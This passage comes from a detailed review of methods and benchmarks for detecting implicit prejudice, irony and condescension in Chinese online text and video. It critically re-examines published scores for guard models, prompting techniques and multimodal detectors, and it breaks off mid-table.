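A guard model is a language model trained to label unsafe text, usually in conversations with a chatbot. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how Alibaba built one from 1.19 million examples, 27 percent of them in Chinese:

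1. Language models wrote user requests for each kind of risk. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to flag harmless words.
2. The developers collected replies to such requests. For unsafe replies, they used models without safety training, because ordinary chatbots rarely produce them.
3. Several Qwen models voted on the labels. On a small set that people had labelled, the votes reached an F1 above 0.9.
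4. To find borderline cases, the developers split the data in half. On each half, they trained models that flagged text readily and models that flagged it reluctantly, and used them to label the other half. Where the two kinds disagreed, the example received the label "controversial".
5. The developers used a larger Qwen3 model to correct noisy labels and fine-tuned the guard on the result.

A company that uses Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

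Qwen3Guard has no published score for prejudice. Its "Unethical Acts" category combines discrimination, stereotypes and hate speech with insults, defamation, extremism and other content. The closest available test is RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The table gives F1 on the Chinese part of RTP-LX and on two English tests of chatbot safety that the developers machine-translated.

| Guard model | RTP-LX, Chinese | ToxicChat, translated | WildGuardTest requests, translated |
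|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard scores 28 points lower in loose mode than in strict mode, so it must label much of the toxic language there "controversial". Anyone building a prejudice detector should therefore start with strict mode and expect more false alarms on ordinary conversations, such as those in ToxicChat. The developers report an average score of 0.85 for Chinese requests, but this uses the better mode for each test. The average in strict mode alone is 0.82. Tests translated from English are also unlikely to contain much Chinese slang or regional prejudice.

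Prior safety training does not seem to help a fine-tuned model detect Chinese hate speech either. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned two older guard models, ShieldLM 14B and ShieldGemma 9B, on STATE ToxiCN in the same way as the ordinary models. With hard matching on all four parts, the guard models scored 0.24 and 0.23, while the ordinary models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 0.24.

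## Stereotypes, metaphor and irony

Small classifiers miss implicit prejudice more often than open insults, even with plenty of training examples. In Lu and colleagues' 2023 tests on ToxiCN, accuracy on implicit posts was about ten percentage points lower than on explicit ones. It was about five points lower than on "reporting" posts, although ToxiCN has fewer than half as many reporting posts as implicit ones. ToxiCN counts all three kinds of post as toxic, so every error is a toxic post that the classifier missed.

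One post that all the classifiers missed was 北京高考400分上清华, "In Beijing, 400 points in the gaokao gets you into Tsinghua." The gaokao is the national university entrance exam. To see the prejudice, a reader has to know that 400 out of 750 is a poor score and that Tsinghua is one of the best universities in China. The reader then has to infer that the claim is false and that it is presumably meant to suggest that people from Beijing get university places they don't deserve. The post states none of this. Even a reader who knows all of it could dispute the label, because the writer might be attacking the admissions system rather than the people of Beijing.

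More training data helps little when each stereotype depends on a different fact. Learning to recognise the claim about exam scores teaches a classifier nothing about Henan people and manhole covers, whereas reporting posts share phrases such as "he said" and explicit posts share a limited stock of insults. Adding a lexicon to the encoder improved its accuracy on implicit posts, but a lexicon can't help with the exam post, which contains no insulting word.

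### Telling the model about rhetorical devices

Implicit posts may be more alike in how they hide their meaning than in what they mean. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model detects such posts better when it has a list of the usual devices for hiding meaning. They started with 43 devices from books on Chinese rhetoric and studies of internet slang, and removed those that had no English equivalent or closely resembled another. Annotators then sorted 200 random ToxiCN posts by the remaining ten devices, and the six most common became the final list.

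| Device | Posts out of 200 | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 62 | 小仙女, "little fairy", as a sneer at women |
| Metaphor | 34 | 大肥猪, "big fat pig", for an overweight woman |
| Argot, the slang of one community | 30 | 被绿, "getting greened", for being cheated on |
| Pun | 18 | A harmless-looking word that sounds like 母狗, "bitch" |
| Abbreviation | 16 | txl, for "gay" |
| Idiom, including dialect | 9 | 基佬, a word for gay men that spread from Hong Kong |

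Irony and metaphor together account for nearly half the posts, but these counts are rough. The instructions discouraged annotators from answering "none", and the three annotators found irony in 49, 63 and 78 of the same 200 posts. Their overall kappa was 0.43.

The mix looks different in English, though the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the English ones describe only posts that a classifier missed. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 hateful tweets that its best classifier, a version of BERT, had missed. Irony appeared in 15 percent, metaphor in 7 percent, idiom in 17 percent and coded symbols, such as white supremacist abbreviations, in 15 percent. Another 19 percent relied on the link between two clauses. In "I like him and he's white", for example, "and" hints at a reason, which could not be detected with a list of words or devices.

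Wei and colleagues used their list in two ways. First, they put it in the prompt and asked the model whether a post was implicit hate speech or neutral. Second, they used the model as an encoder. They fed it the post together with the list, took the numbers that the model computed internally, and trained a simple classifier on them. In one version, the model read the post six times, once with each device, and the classifier received the average:

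E = (1/6) × [f(c₁, s) + … + f(c₆, s)]

Here s is the post, cₖ is the information about one device, and f(cₖ, s) is the list of numbers that the model computes for the two together. Every post gets the same six devices. Neither method requires the model to identify which device a post uses, so the list of devices is more a general hint than an analysis of the post.

The prompts did badly on ToxiCN. Adding the list lowered F1 for two of the three models, whichever combination of names, explanations and examples it contained. The best F1, 0.66, came from a prompt without the list. A detector that flagged every post would have scored 0.67, because half the posts in this test were hateful.

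Training a classifier on the model's internal representations worked much better, but most of that improvement did not come from the devices. Wei and colleagues tried 21 ways of adding the list, and the table compares their average and best F1 with the F1 without the list.

| Dataset | Model | Without the list | Average of 21 | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | Baichuan2 13B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
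| | Chinese Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| | Chinese Llama 2 13B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Latent Hatred (English) | Baichuan2 13B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| | Chinese Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | Chinese Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ISHate (English) | Baichuan2 13B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | Chinese Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| | Chinese Llama 2 13B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

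On average, the list raised F1 by one to three points for the Llama models and lowered it for Baichuan2. Wei and colleagues emphasise the best results, about four points above the baseline on ToxiCN, but the best of 21 attempts is partly luck, and a builder can't know in advance which attempt will score highest.

The Chinese results are also weak evidence about implicit prejudice specifically. Wei and colleagues counted all 5,645 hateful posts in ToxiCN as implicit, whereas Lu and colleagues labelled only 1,995 of them that way. One example of metaphor in the annotation guidelines is a writer's statement that they would hug a dog but not a Black person, which is openly insulting. The two English datasets are a better test because they separate implicit from explicit hate speech.

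The list can also cause false alarms. The method flagged one harmless post, "xswl, the original poster's signature", where xswl is roughly the Chinese "LOL". Ordinary jokes also contain abbreviations, slang and irony, so a model that checks for these devices may treat them as signs of hatred.

Large models and guard models of the time also handled metaphor poorly. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o frequently misread metaphorical hate speech in English, and that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified it as harmless.

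### Supplying the missing information

Identifying a post's rhetorical device doesn't supply the background knowledge needed to understand it, such as facts about Tsinghua or the gaokao. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao et al., 2026) therefore sorts posts by what a reader would need to know. "Shallow" posts mean what they appear to mean, whether hateful or harmless. "Targeted" posts allude to a person, place or event, such as a joke that the Atlantic is a big cup of bubble tea, which refers to enslaved people thrown overboard. "Context-dependent" posts are ambiguous unless the reader knows the situation, as when someone calls a woman "brave" for wearing a certain outfit.

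Their detector handles Chinese posts as follows:

1. A small BERT model sorts each post into one of the three categories.
2. For shallow posts, another BERT model decides directly whether the post is hateful.
3. For targeted posts, the large model DeepSeek-V3 first explains what the post refers to, without being told to look for hate. A BERT model then reads the post and the explanation together. It also trains itself on the new posts, using the labels it predicts most consistently.
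4. For context-dependent posts, DeepSeek-V3 infers a likely context and then judges the post. It follows a written guide that a set of prompts has revised after practice on ten labelled examples.

Wang and colleagues also tried each treatment on the wrong category, which shows where the extra information helps. The table gives accuracy on two Chinese datasets, STATE ToxiCN and the smaller ProsCons.

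| Category and dataset | Small model alone | Explanation and self-training | Inferred context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, STATE ToxiCN | 79% | 72% | 84% |
| Shallow, ProsCons | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Targeted, STATE ToxiCN | 70% | 75% | 73% |
| Targeted, ProsCons | 88% | 93% | 72% |
| Context-dependent, STATE ToxiCN | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Context-dependent, ProsCons | 86% | 91% | 91% |

The intended treatment raised accuracy on targeted and context-dependent posts by 5 to 9 points over the small model alone. The gains on two English datasets were larger, between 8 and 21 points. On shallow Chinese posts, explanations and self-training lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points. Inferred context improved results on one dataset but made them much worse on the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that large models sometimes refuse to respond to obvious abuse, which disrupts the later steps.

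These gains probably overstate what background knowledge contributes. The small model had only five labelled examples of each answer, so it was easy to improve on. Explanations and self-training were also tested together, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

A builder with a few hundred labelled posts may not need Wang and colleagues' full detector. They also trained AmpleHate, an encoder classifier that looks for links between a possible target and the rest of the post, on 800 labelled examples. It reached 73.6 percent accuracy on STATE ToxiCN, against 74.7 percent for the full detector. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and AmpleHate's F1 was eight points higher. The full detector was also slow, taking 3.6 seconds per post on ProsCons, while the small models they timed took less than a tenth of a second.

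Even with the extra help, the detector was ten points less accurate on context-dependent posts in STATE ToxiCN than on shallow ones. One post it missed insinuates that a woman owes her quick promotion to the way she deals with the men above her. Wang and colleagues attribute the miss to the post's positive workplace words. The stereotype is very common, so the model probably failed to apply knowledge it had.

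An easier way to teach a classifier such uses of ordinary words is to train it on its own mistakes. After Ren, Zhao and Wang retrained their COLD classifier on 320 of its errors, it could distinguish some hostile uses of a word from neutral ones. For instance, both versions accepted "This is the simple wish of ordinary people", but only the retrained one flagged a post that sneers at Chinese men as "so ordinary and yet so confident". Other newly detected posts contained no group prejudice, such as one that asks why someone who will die anyway doesn't carry a coffin around.

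Their counts for the app Xiaohongshu give a rough measure of the effect. The original classifier found only 24 offensive comments in total, so it found at most 17 percent of the 144 implicit ones. The retrained classifier found 83, so even if these included all 24 explicit comments, it found at least 41 percent of the implicit ones. But false alarms rose from about 30 to about 100 of the 332 harmless comments, so retraining added more false alarms (about 70) than correct detections (59).

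The labels were also uncertain. Annotators across the four platforms reached a kappa of 0.55, and their agreement ranged from 92.5 percent on Zhihu to 62.5 percent on Tieba.

### Irony and current large models

Irony is harder for a model to handle than a missing fact because a writer may mean the opposite of what the words say. In one common style, which Chinese internet users call 阴阳 (yinyang), a writer mocks a view by seeming to endorse it. Wei and colleagues give the example "We gays are just too correct", which pretends to agree that gay people are always right. A writer can also use this style against prejudice, by praising a sexist opinion with absurd enthusiasm. A detector that recognises the irony therefore still has to work out whom the writer is mocking.

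*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) reports the most detailed test of current models on yinyang irony. It covers five models as they stood in July 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3 and MiMo-V2.5. Zhou prepared 300 statements in three styles: formal Chinese, informal social media language and yinyang irony. The models labelled each version as toxicity, group discrimination or suspected misinformation. Because the statement stays the same, any change in the error rate should come from the style.

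The main test apparently had no "harmless" option, so an error usually means that the model gave a post the wrong label, such as "toxicity" for a statement that discriminates against a group, rather than letting the post through. In most errors, the model chose a label that Zhou considers less serious than the correct one.

Across 1,436 pairs, the error rate rose from 10.9 percent on the formal versions to 23.5 percent on the yinyang versions. The 95 percent interval for the increase is 9.7 to 15.7 points. It widens to between 4.8 and 22.1 points if one also allows for the chance that five other models might have behaved differently, so it is fairly certain that the error rate rises, but not by how much.

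The models' performance worsened most on group discrimination, the category that a prejudice detector needs to identify. Their odds of error (errors divided by correct answers) were about six times as high in the yinyang version, which would turn an error rate of 5 percent into 24 percent. The odds rose by a factor of 1.8 for toxicity and showed no clear change for misinformation.

Informal language alone does not explain this. Zhou also counted how often a model changed the label it had given the formal version. For group discrimination, the odds of a change were five times as high with yinyang irony as with the social-media style. The social-media versions may also contain some unintended irony. Of two outside readers who checked them, one found irony in 26 percent and the other in 58 percent.

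GPT-5.5 was among the models that did worse with irony, although it had scored 0.98 in Yuan and colleagues' tests when asked only whether a comment was harmful. The two tests measure different things, but a high score on ordinary comments does not guarantee good results on ironic ones.

Kimi-K3's error rate was about 2.7 percent in all three versions, while the other four models had error rates of 9 to 19 percent on formal text and 20 to 42 percent on yinyang text. Zhou suggests that Kimi-K3 may understand the irony, or that it may give nearly constant labels regardless of style. The second explanation fits the low error rate only if nearly all the statements have the same correct label or if the model somehow repeats the right answer for each version. A third possibility is that the reference labels favored Kimi-K3, because they started as an AI system's assessments, which people then reviewed,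 and those assessments may have been close to Kimi-K3's own judgments.

### Prompts that mention irony

Zhou tested several remedies on the four models other than Kimi-K3. The most successful was an instruction to classify a text by what its writer means, not by its literal wording. It lowered the error rate on yinyang text from 28.8 to 19.2 percent, and all four models improved. These models erred on roughly 13 percent of formal text, so the instruction removed more than half of the extra errors on yinyang text.

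The key clause about irony worked just as well by itself, lowering the error rate by 9.9 points. A general instruction to be careful lowered it by only 2.0 points, which could be chance. Models seem to need a specific reminder about irony, which a builder can easily add. Zhou cautions that the models may be reacting to the word "irony" without understanding the writer's intention any better.

When a model rewrote each text in formal Chinese before labelling it, errors rose by 21.9 points on yinyang text and by 17.2 points on social-media text. This happened even though the models did best on formal text and the rewritten texts scored 4.23 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Perhaps the rewriting made mock praise seem sincere by removing its exaggerated tone. Zhou notes that a different rewriting procedure might work better.

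An instruction to look for hidden meaning might also make a model flag more harmless jokes. To check this, Zhou ran the models on 80 neutral texts in yinyang style. The original three labels gave the models almost no way to mark a text as harmless, so the false alarm rate of over 80 percent is not very informative. When Zhou added a "benign" option, the false alarm rate was 60.2 percent without the irony instruction and 63.0 percent with it.

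The difference of 2.8 points could easily be chance. Its interval runs from a decrease of 2.8 points to an increase of 8.8, so a sizeable increase is also possible. The larger problem is that the models wrongly flagged most of the harmless ironic texts even without the instruction. Suppose one in ten ironic posts on a platform were prejudiced, and a detector caught all of them but also flagged 63 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of the posts it flagged would be prejudiced. The irony instruction therefore seems more useful for sorting posts already known to be hostile than for finding hostile posts among jokes.

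### Disagreement about the right answer

All these error rates depend on the reference labels, which Zhou's team settled after reviewing the AI system's drafts. Three outside annotators labelled 102 of the texts without seeing the team's answers. Agreement was high for the formal and social-media versions, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.82. For the yinyang versions, kappa was only 0.299, with agreement on 53 percent of the texts. Zhou describes this as agreement between raters, but the percentages make sense only if they compare the outside annotators' majority vote with the team's labels.

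On the 34 yinyang texts in this check, the models' error rate was 28.3 percent against the team's labels and 52.4 percent against the outside majority's. The team's labels themselves differed from the outside majority's on 47 percent of these texts. Error rates on yinyang text therefore mainly measure how often a model agrees with one group of readers, and are poor measures of how well it understands irony.

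The finding that irony makes classification harder is more secure. The increase from formal to yinyang text was 12.7 points with the team's labels and 14.1 points with the outside majority's labels. The benefit of the irony instruction is less certain because Zhou measured it only against the team's labels. The team had created the statements with language models, so it knew each one's intended meaning. The outside annotators had only the text, as a platform's moderators often do. The instruction may have made the models better at recovering the intended meaning without making them agree more with ordinary readers.

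Zhou's texts are also artificial. On a real platform, a writer's earlier posts or the comment they are answering may make the irony obvious. Natural irony may also vary more than 300 statements rewritten in the same way. Builders should therefore test an irony prompt on their own platform's posts before adopting it.

### Measured effects of the design choices

The table compares each choice's effect on implicit or ironic posts with its effect on plainly worded or harmless ones. Changes are in percentage points, and a dash marks a missing figure. The studies use different data and measures, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between rows.

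| Design choice | Plainly worded or harmless posts | Implicit or ironic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list of six devices to an encoder (Wei and colleagues) | – | F1 changed by −10 to +3 on English posts, averaged over 21 variants |
| Adding explanations and self-training (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy fell by 7 and 12 on shallow Chinese posts | Accuracy rose by 5 and 6 on targeted Chinese posts |
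| Inferring the context (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy rose by 4 on one Chinese dataset and fell by 14 on the other | Accuracy rose by 9 and 5 on context-dependent Chinese posts |
| Retraining on 320 errors (Ren, Zhao and Wang) | False alarms rose from 9% to 30% on Xiaohongshu | Recall rose from at most 17% to at least 41% on Xiaohongshu |
| Telling the model to consider irony (Zhou) | False alarms on harmless irony rose by 3, possibly by chance | Errors fell by 10 |
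| Telling the model to be careful (Zhou) | – | Errors fell by 2, possibly by chance |
| Rewriting in formal Chinese first (Zhou) | Errors rose by 17 on social-media style | Errors rose by 22 |

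## Condescension toward vulnerable groups

Condescending writers look down on a vulnerable group, such as disabled people or poor families, through pity, advice or praise. They often want to help, so their language may involve no hostility, unlike ironic posts, in which writers disguise hostility as agreement.

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) explains why kind words can demean vulnerable groups. Such language separates "us" from "them" and presents the group as waiting to be saved. It also tends to offer small acts of charity as answers to deep social problems without mentioning their causes. In one of the paper's examples, "They also have the right to love," the speaker sounds generous while granting people a right they already have.

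Praise can also be condescending when it implies that an ordinary life is a remarkable achievement for a disabled person. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked disabled people in the United States about comments such as one calling a person brave for living with a disability. One participant replied that most disabled people don't want encouragement for ordinary things like buying groceries.

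### Chinese categories and definitions

The main Chinese text dataset is CCPC (2023), which has about 11,000 labelled comments from Weibo and Zhihu. Its five categories roughly match some of the seven in *Don't Patronize Me!*, which covers English-language news.

| Chinese category | What the writer does | Closest English category | English example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | Speaks from above the group, as someone able to help it | Unbalanced power relations | "You can make a difference in their lives" |
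| Spectator | Offers an easy opinion or remedy from the sidelines | Shallow solution | Spending one night in a sleeping bag to combat homelessness |
| Prejudice | Treats a stereotype as fact, in a friendly tone | Presupposition | An economy full of women "will develop beautifully" |
| Appeal | Speaks or gives advice on the group's behalf | Authority voice | Accepting their situation is the first step to a normal life |
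| Compassion | Dwells on hardship to arouse pity | Compassion | A poetic account of migrants in a decaying warehouse during a blizzard |

The English scheme also has a category called "the poorer, the merrier", for text that admires people because of their hardship. None of the Chinese category names clearly covers this kind of praise.

The Chinese and English definitions of condescension also differ. *Towards Patronizing and Condescending Language in Chinese Videos* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the video dataset PCLMM, defines Chinese condescension as discriminatory, falsely sympathetic and hypocritical remarks. The targets are disabled people, women, the elderly, children, single-parent families and people on low incomes. The English definition by Pérez-Almendros and colleagues does not require hypocrisy, and it excludes openly offensive text. A sincere but patronizing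 charity appeal could therefore count as condescending only under the English definition.

Wang and colleagues exempt three kinds of video: vulnerable people describing their own unfair treatment, objective news about discrimination, and public service announcements that show discrimination without discriminatory intent. COLD treats anti-bias speech similarly.

People often disagree about whether a text is condescending. Two annotators labelled each of the 10,637 paragraphs in *Don't Patronize Me!* as condescending, borderline or not condescending, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.41. It rose to 0.61 without the paragraphs that either of them marked borderline. On 590 paragraphs, one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none, which is a lot given that the final dataset has only 995 condescending paragraphs.

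Agreement was higher for PCLMM, with a kappa of 0.72, but its three annotators were all computer science doctoral students aged 25 to 30, so they included no elderly people or children, two of the six target groups. This may affect the labels, because in Phutane and colleagues' study, people without disabilities rated ableist comments as less toxic than disabled people did.

### Low scores from toxicity scorers

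Many researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. When Wang and colleagues used it on the transcripts of their videos, condescending videos averaged 0.37 and the others 0.24, whereas ordinary hate speech usually scores above 0.7. Perspective also gives CCPC's condescending posts much lower scores than posts from COLD. The same gap appears between English datasets of condescension and hate speech.

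The transcript scores may also miss some of the condescension. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation did not mention. The average condescending transcript in PCLMM has 536 characters, so Perspective probably did not process the end of many of them.

Perspective would be poorly suited to detecting condescension even if it had the whole text. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, like ToxiCN's, centres on rudeness, so a polite expression of pity can demean its target and still get a low score.

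Phutane and colleagues compared scorers' ratings of 175 ableist comments in English with disabled people's ratings. The table gives average toxicity ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Rater | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.3 |
| People without disabilities | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.5 |
| Disabled people | 7.1 |

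A Perspective score and a person's rating do not mean the same thing, so the size of the gap between them is hard to interpret. But Perspective also ranked the comments differently than disabled people did, with a rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order.

The large language models in the study, all from 2024, came closer to disabled people's ratings. Their ratings were similar for explicit comments but lower for implicit ones. Disabled people gave an average of 9.7 out of 10 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart", while GPT-4 gave it 3.8. The models also overrated some anti-bias speech. Claude gave a comment objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism 6.6 for ableism, while disabled people gave it 1.3.

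### How PclGPT learns

PclGPT (2024) is the most ambitious attempt to train large language models for this task. It has an English and a Chinese version, and the training has two stages:

1. In further pretraining, the models read 1.09 million English and 315,000 Chinese texts and learn to predict how each one continues. This needs no labels and makes a general model more familiar with the language it will have to judge.
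2. In instruction fine-tuning, the models receive definitions of condescending language together with labelled examples. The examples also carry intensity labels, which grade how toxic a text is.

Grading toxicity by strength can help in principle, because it gives a model more information than using the same label for strong and weak examples. Work on CCPC in 2023 found that adding strength to the labels improved detection.

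PclGPT's intensity labels rely on scores from Perspective, which are a doubtful source. If condescending texts mostly score in the lower half of the scale, the labels will mark them as mild, including some that their targets find very hurtful. A text that contains open insults will get a higher label, even though the English definition of condescension excludes openly offensive text. The labels may therefore teach the model how closely a text resembles ordinary abuse rather than how condescending it is.

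Scores may also mean different things in Chinese and English. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and another in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. They give no such comparison for Chinese, but a builder cannot assume that a score of 0.4 indicates the same intensity in Chinese as in English.

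Nobody will be able to recreate the intensity labels used to train PclGPT. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of English prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by about half. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who wants to repeat the training will need a new source of labels, preferably ratings by members of the groups concerned.

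### PclGPT's results in English and Chinese

PclGPT's macro F1 averaged about 20 points higher on English test sets than on Chinese ones. It scored 0.811 on *Don't Patronize Me!* and 0.889 on TalkDown, both in English, but only 0.702 on CCPC and 0.602 on CPCL, both in Chinese.

The large difference between the languages appears only with the specially trained models. Zero-shot GPT-4 scored between 0.54 and 0.61 in both languages. PclGPT was at least 20 points ahead of GPT-4 on the English sets, but on the harder Chinese set it was at most six points ahead and may have been slightly behind.

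GPT-4's scores are too low to establish whether condescension is harder to detect in Chinese than in English. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.50 on a test set with equal numbers of condescending and harmless texts, and GPT-4 does only slightly better than guessing in both languages. Its scores therefore don't support the conclusion that Chinese is no harder and that the Chinese version of PclGPT simply had worse training.

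Nor do PclGPT's own scores isolate the effect of language, since several other things differ:

- The English and Chinese versions started from different base models, which may have differed in ability before any training on condescension.
- The English version had about three and a half times as many texts for further pretraining.
- The labels follow different definitions, and different groups of annotators applied them.
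- The test sets contain different kinds of text. *Don't Patronize Me!* consists of news paragraphs, TalkDown of replies on the forum Reddit, and CCPC of comments from Weibo and Zhihu.

Wang and Potts found in *TalkDown* that condescension is often impossible to detect in an isolated remark, and that adding the surrounding discussion improved detection. For example, "Well done" may be sincere praise for a hard task or an insult to someone who has just opened a door. A test that includes the earlier comment may therefore be easier than one with isolated posts, in any language.

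The share of condescending texts in a test set also affects the score. In Pérez-Almendros and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 0.71 for condescending paragraphs (precision 0.73, recall 0.69). A random guesser's precision should equal the share of condescending paragraphs, which is 9 percent in the whole dataset. The reported precision for random guessing was 25 percent, so the researchers seem to have tested on a selection with a smaller share of harmless paragraphs.

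If RoBERTa made errors at the same rates on the whole dataset, its precision would fall to about 0.46 and its F1 to about 0.55. That drop of 16 points comes from the mix of texts alone, and it is nearly as large as PclGPT's gap between English and Chinese. (The two measures differ, since PclGPT's scores are macro F1.)

PclGPT's English detector worked better on its English tests than its Chinese detector did on its Chinese tests. No one has yet run a fair test of whether language explains the difference. Such a test would use one multilingual model, equal amounts of training data, and similar texts that bilingual annotators had labelled under the same rules.

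### Categories that people recognise and models miss

Among the Chinese categories, annotators agreed most on compassion, with a kappa of 0.71, but it was the hardest to detect, with an F1 of 0.574. People can recognise appeals to pity fairly consistently, so inconsistent labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the low score.

English results show the same mismatch for a different category. The table lists annotator agreement on *Don't Patronize Me!* and the F1 scores of the RoBERTa classifier and random guessing.

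| English category | Marked passages | Agreement | F1, RoBERTa | F1, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced power relations | 1,307 | 58% | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Compassion | 888 | 66% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Presupposition | 347 | 53% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Authority voice | 327 | 48% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Metaphor | 319 | 53% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Shallow solution | 302 | 57% | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| The poorer, the merrier | 64 | 67% | 0.21 | 0.08 |

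Annotators agreed most about the category "the poorer, the merrier", but RoBERTa nearly always missed it. Only 64 passages were marked with it, which is very little to learn from. When people agree on a category and a model fails for lack of examples, labelling more data is promising because the new labels will be reliable.

The number of examples does not fully explain why F1 differs between categories. Metaphor has slightly more passages than shallow solution but a much lower F1. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues note that the weakest categories tend to be those that require knowledge of the world. Unequal power is easier to detect because such passages often contain telltale words such as "us", "they", "must" and "help". The team thinks compassion was fairly easy to detect in English for similar reasons.

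Why was compassion so much harder in Chinese? One possibility is that short comments on Weibo contain less of the flowery description that marks pity in news stories. Another is that the category was rarer. If a share s of texts belongs to a category, a detector that flags half of all texts at random has an expected precision of s and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore about

s / (s + 0.5)

Guessing by coin flip gives an F1 of 0.50 for English compassion, which appears in about half of the condescending paragraphs, but only 0.17 for a category that appears in one text out of ten. An F1 of 0.574 would be barely better than guessing in the first case but a large improvement in the second, so the Chinese and English scores for compassion are not directly comparable.

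### What faces add in videos

A speaker's face or voice may show contempt that the words hide. To test this, Wang and colleagues built the PCLMM dataset from videos on Bilibili, a large Chinese video site. They ran 1,800 searches that combined keywords for the six groups with offensive and discriminatory terms, such as "elderly care" with "discrimination". They kept 715 of the 2,654 videos found, totalling over 21 hours. Annotators labelled 196 as condescending and marked the stretches where the speaker's expression was patronizing.

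Their detector, MultiPCL, works as follows:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a Chinese RoBERTa model turns the transcript into a list of numbers.
2. Other models do the same for the video frames, the sound and any faces in the frames. A frame without a face gets a list of zeros.
3. An attention layer compares each kind of input with the others and gives more weight to the parts that matter for the comparison. It can learn, for example, that a certain expression matters more with certain words.
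4. A final layer uses the combined result to classify the video.

Wang and colleagues describe five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. But their published percentages for combined inputs correspond exactly to whole numbers of videos in a single test set of 144, of which 40 are condescending. The table uses counts calculated from those percentages, and each arrow shows the change when faces are added.

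| Other inputs | Condescending videos found, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 104 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 21 → 27 | 11 → 16 | 0.722 → 0.755 |
| Audio and text | 20 → 26 | 14 → 16 | 0.691 → 0.744 |
| Video and audio | 29 → 29 | 21 → 14 | 0.741 → 0.788 |
| Video and text | 29 → 29 | 17 → 16 | 0.768 → 0.775 |
| Video, audio and text | 29 → 32 | 15 → 15 | 0.782 → 0.811 |

Adding faces as an input improved the macro F1 in all five comparisons, but the gains were small in absolute terms. Adding faces to all the other inputs helped the detector find three more condescending videos, and adding them to video and text removed one false alarm. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team averaged the five best results of each training run.

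The attention layer seems to matter at least as much as the faces. When the team replaced it with an ordinary layer, macro F1 fell from 0.811 to 0.771, the equivalent of five more errors.

Text was the most useful single input. Given only the transcripts, GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.746 and classified 82.5 percent of videos correctly, compared with 84.0 percent for MultiPCL. It detected only 56 percent of the condescending videos, compared with 80 percent for MultiPCL. The text-only results are consistent with a different test set of 143 videos, 34 of them condescending, so the choice of videos could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues did not test large models that process video and sound, which they left to future work.

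It is also unclear what the face model learned. An emotion recogniser detected more anger, sadness and disgust in the condescending videos. But the team took those faces from stretches that annotators had marked as patronising, and the other faces from ordinary frames in the remaining videos, so some difference was to be expected. The recogniser also labelled some contemptuous faces "happy", so a simple scale from negative to positive emotion is not a reliable guide to condescension.

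### What viewers' comments add

Viewers sometimes point out condescension that a detector misses. In *CPCLDetector*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) added 116 condescending videos and 103,000 viewer comments to the dataset. One part of their detector estimates from the comments' wording whether a video is condescending, and another assesses the comments' sentiment using opinion words from CCPC.

They report that the detector's recall on the original videos, without comments, was 12 points higher than MultiPCL's. This figure is inconsistent with their accuracy and macro F1. The precision and recall for the original and the enlarged dataset seem to have been swapped, and the printed recall of 0.89 appears to be the share of harmless videos that the detector judged correctly. The following counts reproduce the published accuracy and macro F1 of all three detectors.

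| Detector and data | Condescending videos found, out of 38 | False alarms, out of 98 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
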